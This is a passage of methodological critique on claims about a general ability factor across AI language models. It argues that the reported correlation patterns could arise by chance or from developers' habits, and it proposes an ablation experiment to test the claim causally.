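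Even the mixed verdict is stronger than the evidence supports. Removing the first component makes most of the remaining correlations negative, whatever the models' skills are. If three quarters of the pairs are negative in each period for this reason alone, we should expect nearly four of the six to keep their sign by chance. Both periods also contain very few models. A stable pattern could just as easily come from developers' lasting habits, such as training for mathematics and programming separately, as from the design of the network.

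The most direct evidence would come from finding an internal process that is stronger in models with a high θ, weakening it in one model, and checking whether that model's scores fall in proportion to their loadings. Researchers would also have to rule out general damage, since disrupting almost any essential part of a network would lower every score. The result would be convincing if abilities that don't load on the factor stayed intact, and if strengthening the same process in a weaker model raised its scores.
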